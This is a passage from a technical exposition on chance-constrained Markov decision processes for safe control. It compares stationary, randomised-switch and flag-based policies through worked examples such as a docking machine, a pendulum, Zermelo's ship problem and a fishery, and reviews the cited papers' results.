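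The dual program avoids this. Every linear program has a dual, with one variable for each constraint of the original and the same optimal value. In this dual, the variables z(s, a) are state-action frequencies, the long-run shares of time that the system spends in s while taking action a. The variables y(s, a) describe the passage from the starting state to the states where the system ends up. For a machine that starts in w, the frequencies in the optimal solution total 5/6 in d and 1/6 in x. In w, only the cautious action has a positive y. Its value, 5/3, is the expected number of steps that the machine spends in w.

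Ávila and Junca derive the policy from these numbers in the same way as the 2025 paper. In a state with a positive long-run frequency, the controller takes actions in proportion to z, and in any other state in proportion to y. The machine spends no long-run share of its time in w, so the controller uses y there and runs the machine cautiously. A minimum safety probability can be added to the dual as one more linear constraint on z, but this rule for choosing actions may then fail.

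For safety alone, an older method for finite models finds K_1 by deleting states, sets the value there to 1 and solves for the probability of reaching it. The average-reward program does this in one step, but needs an extra variable for each state and an extra constraint for each state and action. The older method is better for deciding which states belong to K_1, because deletion depends only on which transitions are possible. A numerical solver works to a finite tolerance and cannot distinguish a gain of 1 from a gain just below it.

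### Level sets of two control systems

In their 2025 paper, Omidi and colleagues computed the safe sets of two standard test systems. The first is the double integrator, an object moving on a line. The controller sets its acceleration within ±2, and a random disturbance of up to ±1 is added. The position must stay between 0 and 4 and the velocity within ±3. The second is an inverted pendulum, a rod that tends to fall over. Its angle must stay within 0.3 radians of upright and its angular velocity within ±0.6 radians per second. The controller can apply a torque within ±3, and the disturbance is at most 0.75.

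They replaced the continuous states with a grid of 161 × 161 points for the double integrator and 201 × 201 points for the pendulum, with 81 actions in each case. For every grid point and action, they simulated a 0.1-second time step 100 times, moved each result to the nearest grid point and used the observed frequencies as transition probabilities. The pendulum has about 3.3 million state-action pairs, which lead to about 6.5 million constraints in the linear program.

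Each system had a core of states with a gain of 1, surrounded by a band where the gain fell to 0. This band was much wider for the pendulum than for the double integrator. As δ fell from 1, K_δ grew only slightly for the double integrator, but for the pendulum it was nearly twice the size of K_1 by the time δ approached 0.4. Requiring certainty therefore excludes many pendulum states that have a good chance of staying safe, but few such states for the double integrator.

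Gravity probably explains most of the difference. The double integrator's controller can always overcome the largest disturbance. In the pendulum, gravity pulls with a strength of 2.9 at an angle of 0.3 radians, which leaves the controller a margin of 0.1 against disturbances of up to 0.75. The controller can always overcome gravity and the largest disturbance together only within about 0.23 radians of upright. Farther out, whether the pendulum stays safe depends on the next few disturbances.

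Ávila and Junca computed level sets for getting an object that drifts in the wind to a target on a 100 × 100 grid. No state outside the target had a gain of 1, so a designer who required certainty would have found no useful starting point. They then simulated 500 runs of the computed policy from each of two starting points on a second grid with obstacles. Every run from the starting point with the higher gain reached the target, while most runs from the other drifted away.

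Omidi and colleagues repeat the pendulum calculation in their 2026 paper and state that the guarantees hold for the estimated finite model and do not automatically extend to the continuous system. One reason is that sampling can miss rare transitions. A transition with a true probability of 0.1 per cent is missing from 100 samples about nine times in ten, and the estimated model then treats it as impossible, which can move a gain from 0 to 1, as with the leaky dock. This is less of a concern in the 2025 tests, where the disturbances are normally distributed but clamped to a fixed range. If clamping moves every outlying value to the nearest limit, the largest disturbance in a given direction comes up in about 16 per cent of draws for the double integrator and 23 per cent for the pendulum, so 100 samples almost certainly include it.

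The rounding to grid points is harder to dismiss. The pendulum's grid points are 0.005 radians apart in angle. At an angular velocity of 0.02 radians per second, the angle changes by 0.002 radians in one time step, which is less than half the spacing, so the model rounds the angle back to its starting value. If the velocity stays the same, the model's pendulum never tilts further, while the real one would drift from 0.2 radians to the limit of 0.3 in five seconds. Halving the grid spacing in both dimensions halves the speeds at which this happens but does not eliminate it. The 2026 paper leaves the discretisation error to future work.

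## The best performance under a required safety probability

For the machine with the hold action, a penalty on violations leads either to constant caution or to holding forever. A designer who accepts violations in 10 per cent of runs wants a policy between these two, and has to write that tolerance into the problem as a constraint.

Omidi and colleagues do this in their 2026 paper. They assume that R and O are both absorbing and that the starting state has a given distribution α. The problem is to

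maximise P(τ_R < τ_O) subject to P(τ_O = ∞) ≥ δ

over all policies, including history-dependent ones. Since both probabilities are gains when the two sets are absorbing, this is the same as the constrained average-reward problem

maximise g_R(α) subject to g_C(α) ≥ δ,

where g_R and g_C are the gains for the rewards 1_R and 1_C, averaged over the starting distribution. As with other constraints on long-run averages, there may be no optimal stationary policy.

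### Tossing a coin once or at every step

The paper shows this with three states: a start, a goal and an unsafe state. In the start state the controller can wait, which changes nothing, or act. Acting leads to the goal with probability 0.1(1 − β), to the unsafe state with probability 0.1β, and otherwise back to the start. With β = 0.2 these probabilities are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.9, so a controller that keeps acting eventually reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and the unsafe state with probability 0.2. Suppose the required safety probability is 0.84, which allows a risk of 0.16.

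Always acting is too risky. Acting with probability q at each step and waiting otherwise is just as risky for any q above 0. The run still leaves the start state eventually, and when it does, the probability of becoming unsafe is 0.2. The only stationary policy that meets the requirement never acts, so it reaches the goal with probability 0.

The controller can instead toss a biased coin once before the run. With probability 0.8 it acts at every step, and with probability 0.2 it waits forever. The risk is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, exactly what the requirement allows, and the probability of reaching the goal is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

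For a general β, Omidi and colleagues set the required safety probability to 1 − β(1 − β) and the lottery's probability of acting to 1 − β. The lottery reaches the goal with probability (1 − β)², while the best stationary policy that meets the requirement still never acts, so it never reaches the goal. The gap between the two probabilities of reaching the goal is 0.98 at β = 0.01 and approaches 1 as β shrinks.

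A gap this large depends on the requirement being just above the safety probability of always acting. At β = 0.01, that probability is 0.99 and the requirement is 0.9901. If the designer lowered the requirement by 0.0001, a stationary policy would reach the goal with probability 0.99. The theorem shows how abruptly stationary policies can fail, but it gives little information about how much performance they usually lose.

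The controller can use the time step instead of the coin to decide when to act. Omidi and colleagues use a classical result that every policy has a Markov counterpart with the same probabilities of each state and action at each step. In the three-state example, an even simpler policy is to act for 15 steps and then wait forever. This reaches the goal with probability 0.635 at a risk of 0.159, without randomisation by the controller. If the controller also acts at the sixteenth step with probability 0.286, the probabilities become exactly 0.64 and 0.16. For the machine with a required safety probability of 0.9, the best policy is to be cautious once and then, if the machine is still in w, to hold forever. Under this policy, the machine docks with probability 0.5, has a violation with probability 0.1 and holds with probability 0.4.

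The usual argument for stationary policies replaces an arbitrary policy with a stationary one that has the same occupation measure. Xuan and Wang (2026) explain in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* that this typically requires a discount factor or a process that is certain to stop. They study a related problem in which the controller maximises the probability of reaching one target and must reach another with at least a given probability. They prove that some stationary policy is optimal if the state includes a record of what the run has achieved. Their proof uses the fact that a run that waits forever without reaching either target adds nothing to either probability, so the controller can send it onwards without lowering either one. With a safety constraint, a run that waits forever counts as safe, so sending it onwards may break the constraint.

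### The linear program

In a finite model, a linear program gives the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal. The general method comes from Hordijk and Kallenberg's *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1984), which already noted that the optimal policy may have to be randomised and nonstationary. The variables are again the long-run frequencies z(s, a) and the variables y(s, a) for the early passage, as in the previous section's dual program. The program is to

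maximise Σ_{s∈R} Σ_a z(s, a)

subject to, for every state s′,

balance: Σ_a z(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} p(s′ | s, a) z(s, a),

flow: Σ_a z(s′, a) + Σ_a y(s′, a) = α(s′) + Σ_{s,a} p(s′ | s, a) y(s, a),

and, for the model as a whole,

safety: Σ_{s∈C} Σ_a z(s, a) ≥ δ,

with every z and y at least 0.

The balance constraint requires that, in the long run, the system enter each state as often as it leaves it. A state that the system eventually stops visiting therefore has z = 0.

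The right-hand side of the flow constraint is the expected number of arrivals in s′ during the early phase, counting the start of the run as an arrival. After each arrival, the system either continues its passage, which contributes to y, or settles, which contributes to z. Brázdil and colleagues explain a similar equation in their program this way. Summing the flow constraint over all states cancels the y terms and leaves a total of 1 for z, as shares of time require.

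The safety constraint requires the system to spend at least a share δ of its time in C. Because O is absorbing, the share of time spent in C equals the safety probability.

For a machine that starts in w, can hold, and must be safe with probability 0.9, the solution is:

| Variable | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| z in d | 0.5 | probability of ending up docked |
| z in x | 0.1 | probability of a violation |
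| z(w, hold) | 0.4 | probability of ending up holding |
| y(w, cautious) | 1 | expected number of cautious steps |

The flow constraint at w is 0.4 + 1 = 1 + 0.4 × 1. The machine arrives in w an average of 1.4 times, once at the start and 0.4 times after a cautious step that leaves it there.

For δ above 5/6, the highest probability of docking is 5(1 − δ). Raising the required safety probability by one percentage point therefore lowers the highest docking probability by five points, and 5 is also the penalty at which being cautious and holding are equally good. With more states, the curve of best results consists of several straight segments, and deterministic stationary policies achieve the results at its corners.

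The program has a solution exactly when the highest safety probability, averaged over the starting distribution, is at least δ, so not every starting state has to belong to K_δ. For example, suppose the original machine, which cannot hold, is equally likely to start docked or working. Its highest safety probability is then (1 + 5/6)/2, or about 0.917, which meets a requirement of 0.9 even though the working state w is not in K_0.9.

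### Where the usual policy goes wrong

The linear program gives frequencies, but the controller needs a policy that produces them. Ávila and Junca solve a constrained problem of this kind, in which the system may continue after a violation and a flag records whether one has happened. They penalize violations and derive a linear program from the penalized problem. They then choose actions by the rule from the previous section, in proportion to z where z is positive and to y elsewhere. If violations end the run, their program is the same as the one above.

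The rule fails for the machine. The controller starts in w and, since z(w, hold) is 0.4, holds whenever it is there, so it never docks. Giving y priority over z doesn't help, because the machine would then always be cautious and have a violation with probability 1/6, above the allowed 0.1.

Ávila and Junca's proof wrongly treats the program's frequencies as the frequencies of this policy. With a single reward this error is harmless, because the rule produces a policy with the highest gain even if its frequencies differ from z. Omidi and colleagues point out that the rule also works when the program's solution is a corner of its feasible region and exceeds the required safety probability. When the safety constraint is binding, different policies tie at the optimal Lagrange multiplier. For the machine, being cautious and holding tie at a multiplier of 5. Only the right mixture of the two docks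 as often as possible while satisfying the constraint, and no stationary policy produces that mixture.

Brázdil and colleagues found a related mistake in an earlier paper, which had claimed that randomised stationary policies could always come arbitrarily close to the best trade-offs between several long-run averages. Their counterexample has two states and deterministic transitions. The controller can stay in the first state or move to the second, from which it cannot return. There are two rewards, and each state gives 1 per step of a different one. Tossing a fair coin once at the start to decide whether to stay or move gives an expected average of 0.5 for each reward, but under any stationary policy one reward averages 1 and the other 0.

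### One random switch

Krass and Vrieze (2002), in *Achieving target state-action frequencies in multichain average-reward Markov decision processes*, had already shown how to produce any feasible set of frequencies. The method uses two stationary policies and one random switch between them. Omidi and colleagues apply it to the solution of the linear program:

- The early policy chooses actions in proportion to y, or to z in states where y is 0.
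- The final policy chooses actions in proportion to z, or to y in states where z is 0.

Write z_s and y_s for the totals over all actions in state s. The controller begins with the early policy. Each time it arrives in a state s, including at the start, it switches permanently to the final policy with probability

z_s / (z_s + y_s),

and it never switches in states where z_s is 0. It makes this draw before choosing its action.

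By the flow constraint, the expected number of arrivals in s during the early phase is z_s + y_s, and z_s of these should be the last of that phase. The formula for the switching probability achieves this by making the controller switch in s with overall probability z_s. The state at the switch therefore has distribution z, and the final policy preserves this distribution by the balance constraint. The long-run frequencies and both probabilities then equal those of the program.

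For the machine, the early policy is to be cautious and the final policy is to hold. On each arrival in w the machine switches to holding with probability 0.4/1.4 = 2/7. If h is the probability that it ends up holding, then

h = 2/7 + 5/7 × 0.4 × h,

because a machine that does not switch takes a cautious step, which returns it to w with probability 0.4. The solution is h = 0.4, as required.

The controller needs only one bit of memory, to record whether it has switched. Brázdil and colleagues prove that one bit is enough for any number of long-run averages. Krass and Vrieze show that a stationary policy suffices if the modeller stores the same information by adding certain states and actions to the model.

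Some designers may still want a stationary policy in the original model, since it is easier to check and has no mode to lose track of. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (2020) describes a method that always finds a stationary policy with the required long-run behaviour if one exists. In the three-state example, however, the only stationary policy that is safe enough waits forever.

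### Six states

A larger example in the paper by Omidi and colleagues has six states and three actions, one of which keeps the system where it is. The run starts in one of the first three states with nearly equal probability. The fifth state is the goal and the sixth is unsafe. For a required safety probability of 0.85, the results are:

| Policy | Probability of reaching the goal | Safety probability |
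|---|---|---|
| final policy throughout | 0.3832 | 0.9574 |
| early policy throughout | 0.5905 | 0.8125 |
| one random switch | 0.5369 | 0.85 |

The final policy, which the usual rule produces, is much safer than necessary, while the early policy is not safe enough. The switching policy meets the requirement exactly and reaches the goal 40 per cent more often than the final policy. Choosing one policy at random before the run, the early policy with probability 0.741 and the final policy otherwise, would give the same probabilities of staying safe and reaching the goal.

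The figure of 40 per cent overstates how much a stationary controller must lose, because the final policy is not the best stationary policy. The published transition probabilities are enough to compute a better one. The early and final policies differ in the third state, where the early policy moves on and the final policy stays. Randomising between moving on and staying fails there for the same reason as in the three-state example. But the controller can always move on from the third state and randomise in the second state between two actions that both lead to other states. If it takes the third action there with probability 0.744 and the second action otherwise, its safety probability is 0.85 and it reaches the goal with probability 0.497. The random switch gains 8 per cent over this policy.

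### A ship in a river

Omidi and colleagues also test the method on a version of Zermelo's navigation problem, in which a ship has to reach a port despite the wind. The ship starts upstream of a circular island, and the port lies beyond the island, next to the lower bank. The wind has strong random gusts, and on average it pushes the ship back and towards that bank. Hitting the island or leaving the river is a violation. The ship can drop anchor in shallow water near the upper bank and stay safe there forever.

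They solved the linear program for 12 required safety probabilities and compared the switching policy with the stationary policy that the usual rule derives from the same solution. These are seven of the results:

| Required safety | Reaches port, random switch | Reaches port, stationary | Safety of the stationary policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6500 | 0.6691 | 0.6691 | 0.6691 |
| 0.6692 | 0.6690 | 0.6204 | 0.7122 |
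| 0.7614 | 0.5553 | 0.5115 | 0.7898 |
| 0.8250 | 0.4510 | 0.4354 | 0.8334 |
| 0.8750 | 0.3402 | 0.3402 | 0.8750 |
| 0.9322 | 0.1600 | 0.1380 | 0.9375 |
| 0.9500 | 0.0829 | 0.0829 | 0.9500 |

At a requirement of 0.65 the constraint has no effect, because the policy most likely to reach the port is safe with probability 0.6691. Raising the requirement to 0.6692 narrowly rules that policy out. The usual rule then produces a policy with a safety probability of 0.7122, well above the requirement, and the ship reaches the port less often. With the switching policy, the ship reaches the port almost as often as it did under the policy that was ruled out.

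The largest relative gain from switching is 15.96 per cent, at a required safety probability of 0.9322. This gain is large partly because arrivals are rare at that requirement, and the absolute difference is only 2.2 percentage points. The largest absolute difference in the paper's results is 4.9 points, at a requirement of 0.6692. There is no difference at 0.875 or 0.95. As in the six-state example, the comparison is with one particular stationary policy, and a better stationary policy may exist.

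The required safety probability matters far more than the choice between these two policies. With the switching policy, the outcomes are:

| Required safety | Reaches port | Anchors forever | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0829 | 0.8671 | 0.0500 |
| 0.85 | 0.4013 | 0.4487 | 0.1500 |
| 0.65 | 0.6691 | 0 | 0.3309 |

At 0.95, the ship meets the requirement mainly by anchoring permanently, which it does in 87 per cent of runs. It reaches the port in 8 per cent. Lowering the requirement to 0.85 adds about 3.2 arrivals for each additional violation. Removing the constraint altogether adds only about 1.5 further arrivals per additional violation. Anyone choosing δ needs figures like these, because the arrival rate cannot be inferred from the safety probability alone.

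As with the pendulum, these numbers come from an estimated model on a grid, here with 100 simulated gusts for each position and heading. Evaluating the switching policy separately in this model reproduced the program's values. The actual probabilities of arrival may be somewhat lower, because the optimiser chooses among 41 headings and tends to pick those whose simulated gusts were favourable by chance.

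### Risk before and after the lottery

In the three-state example, the allowed risk is 0.16. If the controller tosses its coin before the run and the result is to act, the risk from then on is 0.2. The constraint holds on average over the two outcomes of the toss, but an operator who saw this result would know that the run's risk exceeds the limit.

Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that, in constrained problems more generally, averaging over events that have already happened can break Bellman's principle, which says that an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it leads to. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse Haviv's example. With probability 0.5, the system enters a region where it spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. Otherwise, the controller chooses between a region with 5 per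 cent bad time and a reward of 10 per step, and one with 10 per cent bad time and a reward of 20. The expected share of bad time must not exceed 12.5 per cent. A controller planning from the start has to choose the region with 5 per cent, because (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5 meets the limit and (20 + 10)/2 = 15 exceeds it. But a controller that began at the moment of choice could take the more rewarding region, because its 10 per cent bad time is within the limit.

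Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit along the way. The unlucky branch has used part of the allowed risk, so the limit at the moment of choice is 5 per cent, and the original policy is still optimal under that limit. They concede that this is not entirely satisfactory, because the decision then depends on a branch that can no longer occur.

The adjustment can also make the limit far too loose. In another of their examples, a person wants to limit the risk of going broke before retirement and might win a lottery. The person lives prudently if they don't win, which leaves some of the allowed risk unused. Winning is so unlikely that the constraint then lets a winner squander everything. Similarly, a required safety probability of 0.99 permits a policy that is certain to cause a violation in circumstances that arise in one run out of 200.

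Whether this matters depends partly on whose risk the constraint is meant to limit. The operator and the single user of the file-hosting service needed different measures for a similar reason. An operator with 1,000 copies of the three-state system should expect 160 violations with the lottery, and seeing the coins would not change that number. For someone aboard a single vessel whose coin has selected the action, the relevant figure is 0.2.

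The objection is much weaker if the controller spreads its randomisation over the run. All three of these policies reach the goal with probability 0.64 and have an overall risk of 0.16:

| Policy | Highest risk of a later violation, given all tosses so far |
|---|---|
| one toss before the run | 0.2 |
| random switch, with probability 1/41 on each arrival | 0.164 |
| act for 15 steps, toss at the sixteenth, then wait | 0.16 |

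With the random switch, the risk is 0.16 before each draw. If the draw does not trigger the switch, the risk rises to 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.164. With the clock, the risk starts at 0.16 and can only fall while the run remains in the start state. The result for the random switch assumes that nobody can see future draws. If the controller generated all its random numbers in advance, an operator who read them could identify the runs that switch late, which have a risk close to 0.2.

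Spreading out the randomisation does not help when all the risk comes from a single decision. Suppose that acting once leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and to the unsafe state with probability 0.2. Any policy that sometimes acts has a risk of 0.2 in the runs where it does, however low its average risk over all runs. The designer must either accept that risk or give up the goal.

One could require the limit to hold for every run separately. Haviv favoured constraints of this kind, which apply to the long-run average along almost every run. Ross and Varadarajan's *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) proves that if any policy meets such a constraint, some stationary policy meets it and comes as close as desired to the best reward. However, this requirement is too strict for safety. When O is absorbing, the long-run share of safe time along a run is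 either 1 or 0, so requiring a share of at least 0.84 in almost every run means allowing no violations, and the three-state system would have to wait forever.

Replanning at every step with the full allowance is also a mistake. In the three-state example, a controller that did this would toss its coin again on every return to the start state and act with probability 0.8 each time. This stationary randomised policy has a risk of 0.2, which exceeds the allowance of 0.16. A controller that restarted its clock at every step would never stop acting, so its risk would also be 0.2. A controller that replans has to carry over its remaining allowance. After one action that returns it to the start state, that allowance is (0.16 − 0.02)/0.9, or about 0.156, and it shrinks further with every action after that.

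## What happens to the value and the policy after a violation

After a violation, the safety probability is 0 for the rest of the run, even if a repair returns the machine from x to w. A required safety probability therefore no longer restricts the controller, even though the machine keeps running and can enter x again.

### Three models of the aftermath

A modeller can end the run at the first violation, make the unsafe state permanent, or let the system continue and record the violation in a flag. The safety probability from w is 5/6 in all three models. The models differ in which rewards and costs can occur after the violation.

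Ending the run after a violation is a suitable way to model a crash, but it also ends all costs, so minimising cost can favour a violation. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2022) gives an example with four states in a row: a failure state, two ordinary states and a goal. Every step costs 1 until the run reaches either end. In the state next to the failure state, the controller chooses left or right and moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7. In the other ordinary state it has no choice, and it moves to the goal with probability 0.3 and back with probability 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.95, always choosing left costs 1.6 on average and always choosing right costs 3.0, because going left ends the run sooner. Without a constraint, always choosing left therefore minimises the expected cost, even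 though it fails with probability 0.89, compared with 0.59 for always choosing right.

Making the unsafe state permanent avoids this, provided the costs continue there. In the 2025 paper by Omidi and colleagues, every state outside C leads back to itself under every action. Actions in x then have no effect in the model, so the computed policy's choice there is arbitrary. If the real system can leave x, its designer needs another way to choose actions there.

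The third model keeps two copies of every state, one for runs that have been safe so far and one for runs that have not. Omidi and colleagues (2026) note that this duplication is necessary only if the controller may continue after entering O. They add that whether a policy is stationary depends on the model. A policy that is cautious in w before a violation and fast afterwards depends on the history in the original model, but is stationary in the third model.

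### One physical state, two values

With the flag, the repaired machine in w has a different value from one that has never been in x. The table gives the safety probability for each first action in w if the controller acts optimally afterwards.

| First action in w | Flag not set | Flag set |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | 0.833 | 0 |
| fast | 0.800 | 0 |
| loiter | 0.792 | 0 |

With the flag set, all actions have the same value. Even in x, if the controller could refuse the repair and leave the machine there, refusing would have the same value as accepting. A more accurate computation would not break the tie, because the values are equal. If the software breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, the order of the list would determine whether the machine is repaired.

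The actions still have very different consequences for a machine that has just returned to w:

| Action always taken in w | Expected further unsafe steps | Expected steps until docked |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| fast | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| loiter | infinite | never docks |

Often a second objective breaks the tie. Suppose the controller must maximize the safety probability and, among the policies that do so, pick the one that docks the machine soonest on average. The best policy is to be cautious until the first violation and fast afterwards. It docks the machine after 2.29 steps on average, compared with 2.4 for being cautious throughout, and both policies have a safety probability of 5/6. The time saved comes entirely from runs with a violation, in which the machine takes more risk after the violation than before it.

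### Reaching the goal with a limit on violations

Ávila and Junca study a problem in which the controller continues after a violation and can still succeed:

maximise P(τ_R < ∞) subject to P(τ_O < ∞) ≤ ε.

Unlike the reach-avoid probability, the objective counts every run that reaches the goal, including those that went through O first.

An example with five states shows why the controller needs to remember violations. State 4 is the goal, and entering the set O, which contains states 1 and 2, is a violation. The probability of a violation has a limit ε of 0.5. The run is equally likely to start in any of the five states, and runs that start in 1 or 2 violate at once, which already uses 0.4 of the allowed 0.5. From state 1 the system moves to state 3, where one action leads through state 2 to the goal. The other action avoids state 2 but cannot guarantee reaching the goal.

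A run that reached state 3 from state 1 has already violated, so it can pass through state 2 without counting further against the limit. A run that started in state 3 may take that route with probability at most 0.5. A stationary policy must use the same action probabilities in state 3 for both runs. If the other action always leads to state 5, a dead end, the best stationary policy reaches the goal with probability 0.6, while a policy that can also depend on whether a violation has occurred reaches it with probability 0.7.

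In this example, a clock would work as well as a flag, because runs from state 1 reach state 3 at step 1 and the other runs start there at step 0. A clock is not enough in general, because we cannot tell from the time whether a repaired machine in w has been through x.

Ávila and Junca add the flag to the state and give the constraint a price λ, its Lagrange multiplier. In the enlarged model, each step at the goal earns 1 and each step with the flag set costs λ. They also make the goal absorbing, so the model leaves out any violations after arrival. The long-run average is then

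P(τ_R < ∞) − λ P(τ_O < ∞),

and adding λε gives the Lagrangian of the original problem. They prove that a controller loses nothing by remembering only the flag instead of the whole history. They also prove that, in a finite model, minimising over λ gives the true optimum, which a linear program can compute. (Their rule for deriving a policy from that program can fail, as the previous section showed.)

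After a violation, the penalty λ applies at every step whatever the controller does, so it cannot influence any decision. The controller then maximises its chance of reaching the goal.

For the machine with repairs and the hold action, the best policy in the previous section at a tolerated risk of 0.1 was to be cautious once and then hold, which docked the machine with probability 0.5. Now the one run in ten that has a violation can still succeed, because the controller is then free to keep being cautious until the machine docks, which is certain to happen eventually. This raises the probability of docking to 0.6, and the penalty for a violation at which being cautious and holding are equally good rises from 5 to 6.

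Ávila and Junca simulated 500 runs of an object drifting in the wind on a 100-by-20 grid, for several limits and starting distributions. The object steered around obstacles until it hit one, then stopped avoiding them. This is the correct solution to the problem as they state it. It would be sensible if the first hit did all the damage, for example by breaking a seal, but not for a boat that could survive one collision and sink after three.

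### When a violation saves money

A controller that minimises cost can have a reason to cause the first violation as well as to ignore later ones. Schmid and colleagues analyse this in their 2023 paper on joint chance constraints over N steps. They minimise an expected total cost, with a cost ℓ(s, a) at each step and ℓ_N(s) at the end, subject to a safety probability of at least δ. Their extra bit b is 1 while the run is safe and becomes 0 permanently at the first violation. For a given price λ, the recursion is

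J_N(s, b) = ℓ_N(s) − λb,

J_k(s, b) = min_a { ℓ(s, a) + Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) J_{k+1}(s′, b′) },

where b′ = b × 1_C(s′). The controller receives a single payment of λ at the end if the run was safe throughout. Once b is 0 the payment is lost, λ drops out of the recursion, and the best policy is the cheapest one with no regard for safety. That policy is the same for every λ, so the algorithm computes it only once.

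As λ rises, the policy becomes safer and its expected cost increases. There may be no λ at which a single deterministic policy has exactly the required safety probability δ. In that case, the controller draws one of two policies at random before the run. If their safety probabilities are V_1 < δ ≤ V_2, it draws the safer one with probability (δ − V_1)/(V_2 − V_1). Two policies are enough because each policy corresponds to a point in a plane, with cost on one axis and safety on the other. Mixing policies gives the convex hull of these points, and every point on its boundary is a mixture of at most two of them. The algorithm finds λ by bisection, and each step at least halves the bound on the excess cost.

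Schmid and colleagues call these policies "controversial" for many applications. When every safe action has a high cost, the optimal policy may choose an action that is likely to cause a violation. It does so if the expected reduction in cost, including any reduction after the violation, exceeds λ times the loss in safety probability.

One test compared a single penalty for a violation with an earlier method's penalty of λ for every unsafe step. A vehicle had to stay near the centre of an area that contained a forbidden region, with a required safety probability of 0.9. Both methods met the requirement, at an average cost of 7,260 with the single penalty and 7,580 with the per-step penalty. The saving came after a violation, when the vehicle continued across the forbidden region under the single penalty but left it as fast as it could under the per-step penalty.

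In another test, the controller sets the catch in a fishery for 100 time steps and must keep at least 13 units of fish throughout with probability 0.75. Below that level the stock almost never recovers. With the single payment, the fleet caught 130.1 units on average and tried to take whatever was left once the stock was at high risk. With the charge for every unsafe step, it caught 121.7 units. But this policy protected the stock only until the last steps, then deliberately crashed it when little time was left for charges to build up.

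Schmid and colleagues conclude that the problem suits tasks that restart from the same state after N steps, repeat very many times, and have constraints that no longer matter once a run breaks them. A fishery has none of these properties.

*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces the search for λ with two linear programs. The first finds the best λ and the corresponding values. The second finds the policies to mix, which are the lowest-cost and the safest of those optimal for that λ. For finite models the result is exact, whereas the search only converges to it. The paper also covers reaching a goal before O, using a three-valued flag to mark runs as failed, undecided or successful. A successful run keeps that status even if it enters O later, so the constraint has no influence after a success either.

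### Leaving unsafe runs out of the cost

The 2026 paper by Schmid and colleagues aims to remove the reason for deliberate violations. An airline that minimises fuel use does not regard the fuel saved by a crash as a gain. They therefore give each run a weight a between 0 and 1, which multiplies both the run's cost and its contribution to the safety probability:

minimise E[ a × cost ] subject to E[ a × 1(run is safe) ] ≥ δ.

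The optimiser sets the weights along with the policy. Unsafe runs get a weight of 0, so their costs do not affect the objective.

A safe run can also get a weight of 0 if its cost is very high and the other safe runs are enough to meet the requirement. This is intentional, because if every safe run counted in full, the controller could lower the objective by steering a high-cost safe run into O. The controller must keep track of the cost so far as well as the position, which makes the state space larger. In the tests, this multiplied the number of grid cells by 225.

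An example in the paper has a single decision between two actions. One costs 0 and always causes a violation. The other costs 1 and is safe with probability 0.5. The required safety probability is 0.25. Under the standard formulation, the best policy is to choose between the actions by tossing a fair coin, which has an expected cost of 0.5 and deliberately violates half the time. Under the new formulation, always taking the costly action is equally good. With a weight of 1/2 on each safe run, its weighted cost is 0.25, the same as for the coin toss with full weights. Deliberate violation no longer lowers the cost, but the two policies tie even though the safety probability is 0.5 for always taking the costly action and 0.25 for the coin toss.

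Schmid and colleagues propose a second optimisation to select the safest policy among those that tie. As written, it fails in this example because it maximises the weighted probability of safety, which is 0.25 for both policies. Maximising the unweighted probability, while keeping the original constraint, would select the safer one. Schmid and colleagues found no noticeable ties in their larger tests.

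Those tests use a robot that must reach a target within 15 steps without entering a forbidden area. The required probability of success is 0.6, and the cost is the total of the speeds that the controller commands. The table gives average costs over 1,000 simulated runs on each of four maps:

| Map | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
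| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 0.96 | 6.85 |
| Simple with slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 0.68 | 6.75 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 0.73 | 4.10 |

The new formulation lowers the cost of successful runs by 1 to 24 per cent. Under the standard formulation, failed runs have almost no cost because the robot mostly stays near the start. On the map with the slit, raising the required probability left the cost of successful runs unchanged and only reduced the number of runs in which the robot gave up.

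A run fails if the robot enters the forbidden area or does not arrive in time. The robot that stays near the start fails by not arriving in time, and damages nothing. With the new formulation, failures happen during risky manoeuvres close to obstacles, so they probably include more collisions. If a collision is worse than a missed delivery, the standard policy may be preferable despite its odd behaviour. The constraint gives both kinds of failure the same weight, but a designer could limit the probability of a collision separately.

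The new objective also leaves more actions tied after a violation. Under the standard formulation, the controller still minimises cost. The new objective gives unsafe runs no weight, so the controller has no reason, on cost or safety, to prefer one action over another. This matters for a machine that returns to work after a repair, but not for a crashed aeroplane.

### Whether the original plan stays best

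In Haviv's example from the previous section, an operator who re-evaluates the policy partway through a run will find it still optimal only if the limit has changed along the way. Chong and colleagues show that the multiplier λ, by contrast, can stay the same. With the λ term included in the objective, the original policy still solves Bellman's equation at every state it can reach.

For the machine with the hold action and a required safety probability of 0.9, half the runs have docked after one cautious step and 40 per cent are still in w. The runs in w then need a safety probability of

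(0.9 − 0.5)/0.4 = 1.

Holding is therefore the only option, as in the original plan.

After a violation and a repair, there are three ways to restate the requirement. If the controller keeps to the original plan, the threshold for this run is 0 and every policy is acceptable. If it applies 0.9 to the run as a whole, no policy is acceptable. If it applies 0.9 only to the rest of the run, the risk of another violation is at most 0.1, as it is for a new machine. Renewing the 0.1 allowance after each violation keeps the expected number of violations below 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or about 0.11.

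An argument by Chong and colleagues supports this last option. They propose that constraints should apply only to things the controller can still influence. In Haviv's example, the limit would then apply to the two regions the controller chooses between, but not to the one that chance alone selects. The more rewarding region would be best both at the start and at the moment of choice, but the overall share of bad time would exceed the original limit. Similarly, after a violation the controller can no longer make the whole run safe, but it can still influence whether a second one occurs.

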